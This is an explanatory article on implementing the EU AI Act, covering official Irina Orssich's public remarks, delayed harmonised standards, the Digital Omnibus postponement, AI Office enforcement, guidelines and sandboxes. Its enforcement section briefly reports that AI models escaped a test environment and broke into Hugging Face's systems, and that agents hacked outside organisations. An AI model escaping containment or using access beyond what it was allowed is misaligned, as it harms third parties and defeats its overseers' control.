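# Irina Orssich and the implementation of the EU AI Act

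## Who is Irina Orssich, and what has she said publicly about the AI Act?

Irina Orssich is a German lawyer at the European Commission, the EU's executive body. She has led work on AI policy in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. She helped prepare and negotiate the AI Act and has since worked on implementing it. The fullest written records of her views on the law are Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transcript of the Background Discussion* (2021), from her online interview with the Berlin think tank, and a three-page chapter she signed in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, a conference volume edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025).

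### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, though its duties take effect in stages. It regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk on its overview page *AI Act*.

The top level covers nine practices that the law bans outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the scraping of internet or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The EU added it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act.

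Most of the law's obligations concern the next class, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I), such as a surgical robot, or because it has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. In her introduction to the volume by Raue and colleagues, von Ungern-Sternberg explains that the duties for such systems include risk management, data quality control, technical documentation, record-keeping and effective human oversight.

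Below that level, the law mainly requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most AI systems fall into none of these groups, and the law adds no new duties for them.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can perform many tasks, and companies build them into many systems. All developers of general-purpose models have transparency duties. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage the dangers those models could pose, which the European Commission calls "systemic risks" in *Scope and objectives*.

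Enforcement is also divided between models and systems. In slides on the Act's governance, the EU AI Office (2025), part of DG CONNECT, says that it supervises general-purpose models, that authorities in the member states supervise AI systems, and that an AI Board of member states coordinates. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the model's developer answers to the AI Office in Brussels and the small firm answers to a national authority.

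### Career and post

According to Knowledge4Innovation's speaker profile, *Irina Orssich*, Orssich studied law in Freiburg and European law in Saarbrücken, and in Berlin passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to practise. Before she turned to AI, she worked in audiovisual policy and as a legal adviser on competition and state aid, the EU's rules on government subsidies to companies. *Irina Orssich* from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the same career history and lists her in two OECD expert groups, one on AI incidents and the other on AI risk and accountability.

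*Irina Orssich*, a profile by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, covers a period when she was a senior officer coordinating AI policy. She was team leader for artificial intelligence by June 2021 and Head of Sector for AI Policy by March 2023. A Commission sector is part of a unit, so its head ranks below a head of unit and far below the commissioners who take political decisions. She can explain the law as an insider, but her remarks do not bind the Commission.

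It is unclear whether she still holds the post. The latest dated use of the title is in Biometric Update's *Deep dive* (2025), a notice for an event that January, and the profiles that repeat the title are undated. Her position relative to the AI Office is also somewhat unclear. Von Ungern-Sternberg writes that Orssich has coordinated AI policy in DG CONNECT and at the AI Office, and that she is now responsible for the Commission's implementation of the Act. Both can be true, since the Office is part of DG CONNECT. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units in the Office, including one for regulation and compliance and another for AI innovation and policy coordination. Her sector would fit the latter by name, but her profiles don't specify its unit.

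### Appearances

Many records of Orssich's public speaking are programme entries, which show that an organiser expected her to speak but not what she said. ITIF's profile of her lists three events from 2019 and 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act. In November 2021 she was due to present at a workshop on the draft Act and biometrics, according to the European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act Workshop (virtual)*. Biometric Update's report on the workshop, *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*, includes nothing from her, though it covers at length the remarks of an official from the EU's data protection supervisor, who wanted a complete ban on remote biometrics in public spaces.

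Orssich gave a lecture for the Vienna university TU Wien on 8 June 2021. TU Wien's *The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation* (2021) includes slides, a video and an abstract. The abstract describes a proposal with lighter rules for low-risk AI, stricter rules for riskier systems, a complete ban on specified applications, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for testing AI. It also mentions an intense debate over the proposal's "appropriateness, omissions, specificity, and practicability".

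That last phrase is probably not Orssich's, though it would be an interesting admission from a Commission official if it were. The abstract ends with what "we aim" to achieve, which sounds like the hosts. The same sentence has Orssich as its subject on a second university page, *The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation*, edited by Vitt (2021), but an editor may have replaced the pronoun with the speaker's name.

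Only the title remains of Orssich's talk of 7 March 2023. The programme, Knowledge4Innovation's *AI & Big Data for Innovation Summit 2023* (2023), lists it at a working breakfast with members of the European Parliament, when the Act was still a draft. In January 2025, twelve days before the Act's first bans took effect, she was due to answer questions on the high-risk rules for law enforcement and migration at the European Association for Biometrics' online event *Deep Dive* (2025).

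| Date | Host | Title or subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2019 | Center for Data Innovation (ITIF) | National AI strategies in Europe | Listing |
| 25 March 2020 | Center for Data Innovation (ITIF) | European AI Priorities Over the Next 6 Months | Listing |
| 15 July 2020 | Center for Data Innovation (ITIF) | Is the EU's AI Policy Headed in the Right Direction? | Listing |
| 8 June 2021 | TU Wien | The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation | Abstract, slides, video |
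| 17 June 2021 | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung | Shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence | Full transcript |
| 10 November 2021 | DIN (German standards body) and European Association for Biometrics | Artificial Intelligence Act Workshop | Listing; press report without her remarks |
| 7 March 2023 | Knowledge4Innovation | State of play of the AI Act | Title |
| 26–27 September 2024 | Digital Law Institute Trier | The AI Act: brief introduction | Signed chapter, published 2025 |
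| 21 January 2025 | European Association for Biometrics | AI Act and biometrics, questions and answers | Listing |

Apart from the Trier chapter, there appears to be no published remark of hers from 2024 to 2026, in English or German.

### The June 2021 interview

Orssich spoke to the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung eight weeks after the Commission proposed the law. Philippe Lorenz, who ran the think tank's AI governance project, began by asking why the EU needed to govern AI at all. She talked about promoting AI before she talked about its dangers. The Commission wanted research, skills, data and investment, she said, but Europeans would use AI happily only if they trusted it, and science fiction had left many of them afraid. The draft law was the "trust" half of a package. The other half, a plan with the member states to build up European AI, got far less press, which Orssich said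 was because "everybody likes to complain about these people in Brussels regulating again".

She gave no evidence that legal rules make people more willing to use AI. This was a plausible premise of the policy, but she relied heavily on it to present regulation as a way of promoting the technology.

Orssich said the Commission had chosen to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. European laws on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination already applied to AI, she said, and the new requirements would help to enforce them where AI brought risks of its own. In her view, a system that recommends books or music needed no regulation because people can choose whether to use it. When a listener asked why the draft had no transparency principle for all AI, she replied that the Commission had not found enough risk to justify one.

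She compared high-risk AI systems to cars. A new car model has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against legal requirements, before anyone can sell it, and she said the same should apply to these systems. Buyers should also get clear information, like the leaflet that comes with pills. Human oversight would depend on the system. Someone can review a credit score before it is used, but a person who needs ten or fifteen seconds to react can't provide an effective safeguard in a self-driving car.

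The car comparison can mislead because it suggests an outside inspector. In their chapter for Raue and colleagues, David Restrepo Amariles and Aurore Troussel write that the law relies heavily on companies assessing themselves, which they think could make enforcement less consistent. Self-assessment also affects Orssich's answer about discrimination. She said that if someone believed an AI system had treated them unfairly, the authorities that carried out the conformity assessment would pass their data to the anti-discrimination body or the court. Where the company did its own assessment, the evidence starts out in the company's files, and its value depends on how well the company kept them.

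Another listener doubted that a single check made sense for software that changes all the time. Orssich agreed that there was "a balance to strike". She said that a significant change, including a change of purpose, would trigger a new assessment. The developer of a self-learning system could cover foreseeable changes in the original assessment to avoid repeating it every week.

Lorenz pressed her on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which he said had burdened small European firms more than the large American platforms. Orssich answered that the AI rules should be "much slimmer". She gave the example of a facial recognition system used on the streets of every German city. The GDPR requires a separate data protection impact assessment for each deployment, whereas the AI proposal would require one conformity assessment of the system for the whole European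 market.

That is a fair description of what the developer has to do. But the AI Act does not replace the GDPR, so a city that bought such a system would still have to do the privacy assessment. Article 27 of the adopted Act also requires public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Her example was also awkward, because the draft she was defending already contained a ban on police using real-time facial recognition in public spaces, with limited exemptions.

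Orssich did not want small firms to be exempt, because "what they're doing has the same risk". She also did not want rules that only companies with "an army of lawyers" could follow, so she favored slim rules and practical help, including sandboxes where a firm could test its system together with the regulator. She had high hopes for technical standards, which would turn the law's abstract wording into concrete requirements, and she hoped to work on them closely with the United States. She expected companies to find the standards "relatively easy" to apply. This was her least successful forecast, since the standards came late and the delay became a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

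Orssich also discussed competition with America and China in the interview. She conceded that Europe was far behind on consumer platforms such as Google and Facebook, but thought it was strong in robotics and mechanical engineering, where AI is built into industrial products and is less visible to the public. Regional "digital innovation hubs" were meant to help smaller companies adopt AI, including those far from Berlin or Paris.

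She warned her listeners that the legislators might produce something "very different" from the proposal, and on one large subject, general-purpose models, they did. These models do not come up in the interview, but by the time she next described the law in print, it had a separate tier of rules for them.

### The Trier chapter

Orssich spoke on the opening panel of the Trier conference in September 2024, eight weeks after the Act entered into force. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, spoke next. Judging by Bryson's chapter in Raue and colleagues, Orssich had just explained how the Commission invited anyone to comment on its early plans. Bryson also calls her one of the "heroes in the room" for the last 37 hours of the trilogue, the negotiation in which the Parliament, the member states and the Commission settled the text.

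Orssich's own chapter is drier than the interview and mostly descriptive. According to a footnote, the opinions in it are hers and not the Commission's official position. She writes that the rules are proportionate to the risks and "do not go beyond what is necessary", and that the vast majority of AI systems face no additional obligations. She describes light transparency duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for the very capable ones. Codes of practice, which industry and experts help to draft, supply the detail, and an alert system is meant to let the authorities step in quickly when risks arise. She links this approach to international discussions, particularly those of the G7.

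Two other contributors to the volume are less satisfied with the risk categories. Tobias Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, argues that the "risk-based approach" is a patchwork of several legislative strategies that do not always use the idea of risk in the same way. Patricia García Majado, a legal researcher in Oviedo, supports the aims of the bans but finds the bans themselves vague and full of exceptions. Both objections suggest that the categories are less clear-cut than Orssich's pyramid implies, and a company near a boundary will get little help from the general principle that duties match risks. Neither objection shows that the law goes further than necessary.

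The chapter covers implementation only briefly. Orssich writes that standards "will play a key role" and that following them will create a presumption that a system meets the Act's requirements, provided the Commission adopts them. She lists the AI Office's tasks, including evaluating models and preparing guidelines, and mentions the AI Pact, a scheme of seminars and voluntary pledges to help companies start complying before the deadlines.

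She also gives the timetable as it then stood: bans from February 2025, rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, most of the rest from August 2026, and AI in regulated products from August 2027. For those products she cites Annex II of the draft, which became Annex I in the adopted Act. The Digital Omnibus has since moved the high-risk dates.

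## How do companies show compliance, and why were the high-risk rules postponed?

The AI Act contains little technical detail on how to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. That detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these standards, but following them makes it much easier to show that a system is legal. Most of the standards were still unfinished as the start date for the high-risk rules approached, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules.

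### From request to legal effect

A standard can get special status under the Act only if the Commission has asked for it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026), the Commission must request a standard before it can be cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. CEN and CENELEC are the private standards organisations that took on the work of writing the standards.

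The Commission sent them its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and issued an updated one in 2025. Its FAQ on standards lists ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The request doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models. But JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house research service, says the standards should still work for a high-risk system built on such a model.

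JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its members come from industry, universities and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to complete the process. It covers the procedures a company needs for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems. The working group agreed on a draft on 14 October 2025 and sent it to public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments and vote, until 22 January 2026. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* explains that after a successful enquiry, a committee can either publish the standard or hold a formal vote first. CENELEC's *Formal Vote* requires members who vote no at that stage to give reasons.

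CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the Act.

After the standard was published, the Commission still had to check it against the law and cite it in the Official Journal before it had legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard applies as a harmonised standard, exactly one year after the working group agreed on the draft.

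Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a company can see which requirements the presumption covers. For example, a company that fully follows EN 18286 gets no presumption about the quality of its training data.

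A company can comply without following the standards, but it has to work out its own methods and justify them. Following an existing international standard may not be enough. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different goals from the Act's quality management rules, according to the European Commission. The JRC found a similar mismatch in risk management. International standards tend to deal with risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. If a company uses an unfair tool to screen job applicants, for example, it faces legal and reputational risks, while applicants risk missing out on a job.

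As a fallback, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, and following them brings the same presumption of conformity. Article 41 allows this if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Common specifications are less optional than standards, because a company that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

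### Why the standards were late

The standards bodies were supposed to finish by August 2025, but in April that year they said the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, Euronews).

Committees work by consensus, and the JRC had already described disagreements over what each document should cover as "testing the limits" of their decision-making. The committees also had to write a lot from scratch, because many existing international standards did not address generative AI and product safety standards gave little help with fundamental rights. The new standards needed definite requirements, not just recommendations, so that companies could comply with them and gain the presumption of conformity. But requirements that were too numerous or abstract would be of little use to companies.

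In the autumn of 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The board paused new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, allowed drafts that passed the enquiry to skip the formal vote, and asked for small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Some JTC 21 experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

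The target was delivery by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement. EN 18286 met that target. The table gives the last publicly reported stage of each main document. Except for EN 18286, the information comes from the ETUC newsletter of November 2025, and some of the drafts have probably advanced since then.

| Subject | Document | Last reported stage |
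|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | European draft | Working group dealing with requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Data quality and governance | European draft | Working draft expected in December 2025 |
| Bias | European draft | Working draft expected in December 2025 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | New scope approved, drafting in progress |
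| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | New scope approved, drafting in progress |
| Detailed rules on logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Three-month international ballot due to open on 18 November 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | European draft | With committee leaders and the Commission for preview before public enquiry |

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders have trouble following this work because ongoing drafts are confidential. This matters more than it would for a purely technical standard, such as one setting the dimensions of a plug, because a standard on bias or human oversight involves judgments about how much protection people should get. A company that follows the standard will then be presumed to comply.

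Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reports that the complaint led to an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the standards. In her opening letter of 26 September 2025, Ombudsman Anjinho (2025) asked to inspect Commission documents. Her questions concerned the Commission's role in reviewing the standards and how transparent and inclusive the process was.

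In its reply to her, the European Commission said that it requests standards, the standards bodies draft them, and it then reviews them and decides whether to cite them. It had been firmer in January 2025, when it said in a response that Corporate Europe Observatory published that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" and could only review standards after they had been drafted (European Commission, 2025).

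That may be right about formal powers, but it understates the Commission's influence. The Commission says in the FAQ that its officials sit in on working groups to keep the drafts in line with the Act and catch problems early. It also saw the cybersecurity draft before the public enquiry. If officials can steer a text at that stage, it is reasonable to ask them to account for how it develops.

The Commission has a better answer on inclusiveness. Its request required the standards bodies to make it easier for small firms and civil society to take part. It also points to an EU-backed fellowship programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts working on digital standards of all kinds. This money helps because committee work takes a lot of time. But having small groups of already active people finish the drafts favours those who could afford to take part from the start. Skipping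 the formal vote also removes one of the stages at which civil society organisations have a right to submit an opinion.

In the European Ombudsman's 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission for its "constructive engagement" and its detailed response of 12 February. But on 27 November 2026 she asked it for more transparency around the development of the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

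### The new dates

In April 2025, before the Commission was talking publicly about postponing the rules, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies if the standards were late. He added that developers did not have to use the standards to build high-risk systems, but that having them would make compliance much easier.

By November the Commission also wanted more time. Its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support for companies, as it explained to member states in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Once the Commission decided that enough standards, common specifications or guidelines were available, the rules would apply six months later to Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, and twelve months later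 to AI in Annex I products. Without such a decision, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Parliament and the member states rejected the conditional part and kept the two final dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Ireland considered fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty, according to comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026). A company can plan around a date more easily than around a future Commission decision.

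By fixing the dates, legislators gained certainty but gave up the possibility of an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules for recruitment tools would have started in July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed in January that the support was ready. Under the adopted law, they start in December 2027 however early the standards arrive. If the standards are late again, the two versions produce the same result, because both apply the rules from the final dates.

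| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
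| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the Act's remaining rules kept their date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's machinery law, where they are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament gave the Omnibus its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

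### Example: a small firm selling CV-screening software

If a firm with 30 employees has software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, the software is high-risk under Annex III because it is a recruitment tool, though the firm's size entitles it to some simplified procedures. The deadline has moved sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The firm checks its own software against the Act, because among the Annex III systems only biometric ones can require an outside assessment body. It also prepares the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

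Cited standards would help most with the checking. To meet the requirement for suitable data, for example, the firm has to decide whether its training data represents the people who will apply, which groups to compare and how large a difference in error rates is too large. If there were a cited standard, the firm would follow its method and keep the evidence, and an authority that disagreed would have to show that the software still broke the law. Otherwise, the firm would have to choose a method itself, perhaps with a consultant, and be ready to defend it.

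Even a good standard will leave the firm with difficult decisions. In the JRC's view, standards should tell developers how to choose a suitable accuracy measure and threshold and how to document the choice. It did not expect them to set a threshold for every kind of system. Such guidance is useful, but applying it would still be harder than the "relatively easy" application Orssich predicted in 2021.

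The firm is now between the two situations. It can use EN 18286 for its quality management system and get the presumption of conformity for that part. For requirements without a cited standard, it can use drafts, its own methods and eventually Commission guidelines, which carry no presumption. In its December 2025 slides, the Commission described these guidelines as a way to bridge the gap while standardisation continued. The "temporary alternatives" of April 2025 were therefore still planned, but alongside a postponement.

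The firm could also sell its software before the deadline. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption may not last long for software that needs frequent improvement, but it gives firms a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

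### Was the postponement justified?

The legislators' main argument, according to the recitals, is that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the 2026 date risked raising costs significantly further. This is persuasive for a firm like the one above, which might have paid for its own compliance method in 2026 and then paid again a year later to adapt it to the standards. A large company can absorb that more easily. The shortage of authorities is a separate and arguably worse problem, because firms need someone to answer their questions.

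Companies could always comply without standards, as the Commission said in April 2025 and again when it defended the postponement in its December slides. It is hard to call standards optional and also postpone the law because they are late. The best reply is that standards can be legally optional and still very expensive to do without. That supports some delay, but not necessarily sixteen months.

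The delay also covers duties that have little to do with technical standards. An employer that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about job applicants must tell them so. Employers don't need guidance from JTC 21 to do this, but the duty is in the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. The right to an explanation of certain decisions, in Article 86, also has no practical effect for now because, as the Commission acknowledges in its slides, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Rejected applicants can still use data protection and discrimination law, but they lack the help in enforcing it that the AI Act was supposed to provide. Legislators could have postponed the technical requirements and let the simpler duties start on time.

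Incentives are also a problem, because companies help write the standards and some of them benefit if the rules start later. Even if no one is stalling, postponing the rules after a missed deadline makes the next deadline less credible. Fixed dates partly address this, since further delay in the committee no longer changes the law automatically, and the EU would have to pass another amendment. Pressure against delay also continues. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act.

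How much the extra time helps will depend on how long companies have finished standards to work with before the rules apply. EN 18286 took about nine months to go from agreed draft to adoption, and another three to be cited. At that pace, a draft that JTC 21 agreed on in December 2026 would be cited in December 2027, when the rules for recruitment tools begin.

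## What do the AI Office, guidelines and sandboxes do for companies?

Until JTC 21 finishes more of the standards, companies have to rely on answers from the AI Office, guidelines from the Commission, and sandboxes run by national authorities for help with the AI Act. None of these carries the legal weight of a cited standard, and much of this help, like the standards, is late.

### What the AI Office does

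The AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the Washington think tank CSIS in a 2025 interview, *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, that at least three or four of the office's six units work on policy and on funding research and innovation. Like Orssich in 2021, she presented trust as part of innovation policy.

The Office supervises general-purpose models, prepares guidelines, helps national authorities coordinate and answers companies' questions. The recruitment-software firm from the previous section will mostly go to it for advice.

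That advice comes through the AI Act Service Desk, an online help service. The European Commission explains there that companies do not have to appoint an AI officer, and that staff training in AI needs no outside certificate. It is more cautious on harder questions, such as those about AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. It says the existing rules for systems and models apply to agents, but calls its thinking preliminary. The desk can save a small firm a consultant's fee on basic questions, but its answers do not bind the authority that later inspects the firm.

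Many countries have been slow to set up those authorities. The deadline was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Italy and Ireland had done so by the time the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, updated *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) after the Omnibus, but several countries had still not appointed all their authorities.

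The AI Office can't simply step in for them. The Omnibus widened its role, as the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems developed within the same corporate group as the underlying model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. These changes don't affect small firms that build on someone else's model.

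### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, and order corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

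Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. Sioli compared it to a checklist and said that more than 25 companies had signed by late August 2025. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions. The code makes supervision easier for both sides, but unlike a harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity.

Smaller companies can also benefit from these powers. A model's developer must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. If the recruitment firm can't get that information, it can complain to the Commission, which Gao reports has opened a channel for such firms. The Commission also has a complaint tool for the general public and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

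The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

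It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 2 exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to manage risks from development as well as from use. The Commission probably has a stronger case if the model was already on sale. If the exemption does protect unreleased models, the Office could have very few powers over the experiments that led to a product, despite having full powers over the product itself.

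### Does the Office have enough staff?

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. Before the enforcement powers took effect in August, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also provided support (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

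*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 28 July 2026) gives a lower figure of 36 people for the evaluation unit. The difference may be due to timing or to who counts as a member of the unit. Either way, the team is small compared with the companies whose work it checks, which employ thousands.

Forty people may be enough to review documents from a few dozen developers, especially if most of the developers follow the same code. They seem much less likely to manage in-depth tests of every advanced model. The Commission can hire outside help, and it mentions a call for tenders that includes evaluating the safety of AI agents. The Omnibus recitals call for adequate resources and enough permanent expert staff but do not guarantee them, since funding is left to the normal EU budget process.

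### What guidelines can and can't do

Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law. They can clarify a vague term or give examples, but they cannot add duties to the Act or remove them. National authorities and courts can disagree with them, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. A company that follows the guidelines has a good argument if an authority challenges it, but no legal presumption that it complies.

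The Commission's guidelines are a better guide to enforcement for general-purpose models than for recruitment software, because the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while the authorities of 27 countries have to apply the rules on recruitment software.

The guidelines that matter most to small firms cover whether a system is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems listed in Annex III from the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk. For example, software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that ranks the candidates does not. A developer that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system, though the Omnibus shortened the registration form.

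The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing these guidelines. A spokesperson said it needed more time to take feedback into account, according to Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in DG CONNECT, had told a parliamentary committee that the Omnibus would give "a bit more time" for guidelines and standards.

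The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, in three parts: general principles, AI in regulated products, and the uses listed in Annex III. It said the examples were not exhaustive and that it might update them. The consultation was open until 23 June, according to both Duball and Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). A timeline from the law firm Arendt gives the closing date as 23 July, so the consultation may have been extended. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.

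This delay is harder to excuse than the late standards, because the Commission writes its own guidelines and had known the deadline since 2024. Companies then cited the lack of guidance as a reason to postpone the law.

The Omnibus recitals set two deadlines for more guidance in 2027. Guidelines on combining the Act with existing product rules are due by 1 August, and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September. The second deadline is three months before the rules for the recruitment firm take effect.

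### Taking a product through a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox offers advice about a particular product, which guidelines can't do. The process below uses the recruitment firm as an example and follows the amended Act as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The firm applies to its national authority, alone or together with an employer that wants to use the software, and SMEs get priority. The Commission's detailed rules must ensure that the authority decides within three months and that SMEs pay nothing except, in some cases, exceptional costs.

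Next, the firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. The firm might propose to compare error rates for men and women, then run the software alongside human recruiters at one employer. The data protection authority must take part because CVs contain personal data.

During testing, the authority advises the firm on its obligations and looks for risks to job applicants. If it finds a serious risk that the firm can't adequately reduce, it can stop the test. Privacy law still applies in the sandbox. The Act allows participants to reuse personal data collected for other purposes only for certain public-interest projects, in areas such as health care, energy or public administration, so a commercial recruitment tool is unlikely to qualify.

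At the end, the firm receives an exit report on what it did and what the tests found. It can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Authorities and outside assessment bodies must take both documents "positively into account", which should speed up an assessment. The recruitment firm assesses its own software, so it has no outside assessment to speed up. The report would be most useful later, if an inspector or a cautious customer asked how the firm had tested for bias.

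The firm is protected from fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If the data protection authority helped supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance, the protection extends to fines under privacy law. But the firm remains liable for damage, so an applicant whom the software unfairly rejects during the test can still seek compensation under the usual liability rules.

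Companies can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. They need an authority to approve their plan, and in general the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The European Commission says such tests can last six months and be extended by another six, and that participants must give informed consent. This route may be quicker, but companies get less advice and don't get the sandbox's protection from fines.

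### Will the sandboxes be ready and worth using?

Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. The original deadline was August 2026. It is unclear how many are operating now, although the Act requires the AI Office to publish a list of existing and planned ones.

The new deadline could leave companies too little time to use a sandbox before the high-risk rules apply. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the recruitment firm applies at once, the decision could come as late as 2 November 2027, a month before the rules for the firm's software begin. The firm could still use the sandbox for a later version, but it would have to prepare its first compliant product without it.

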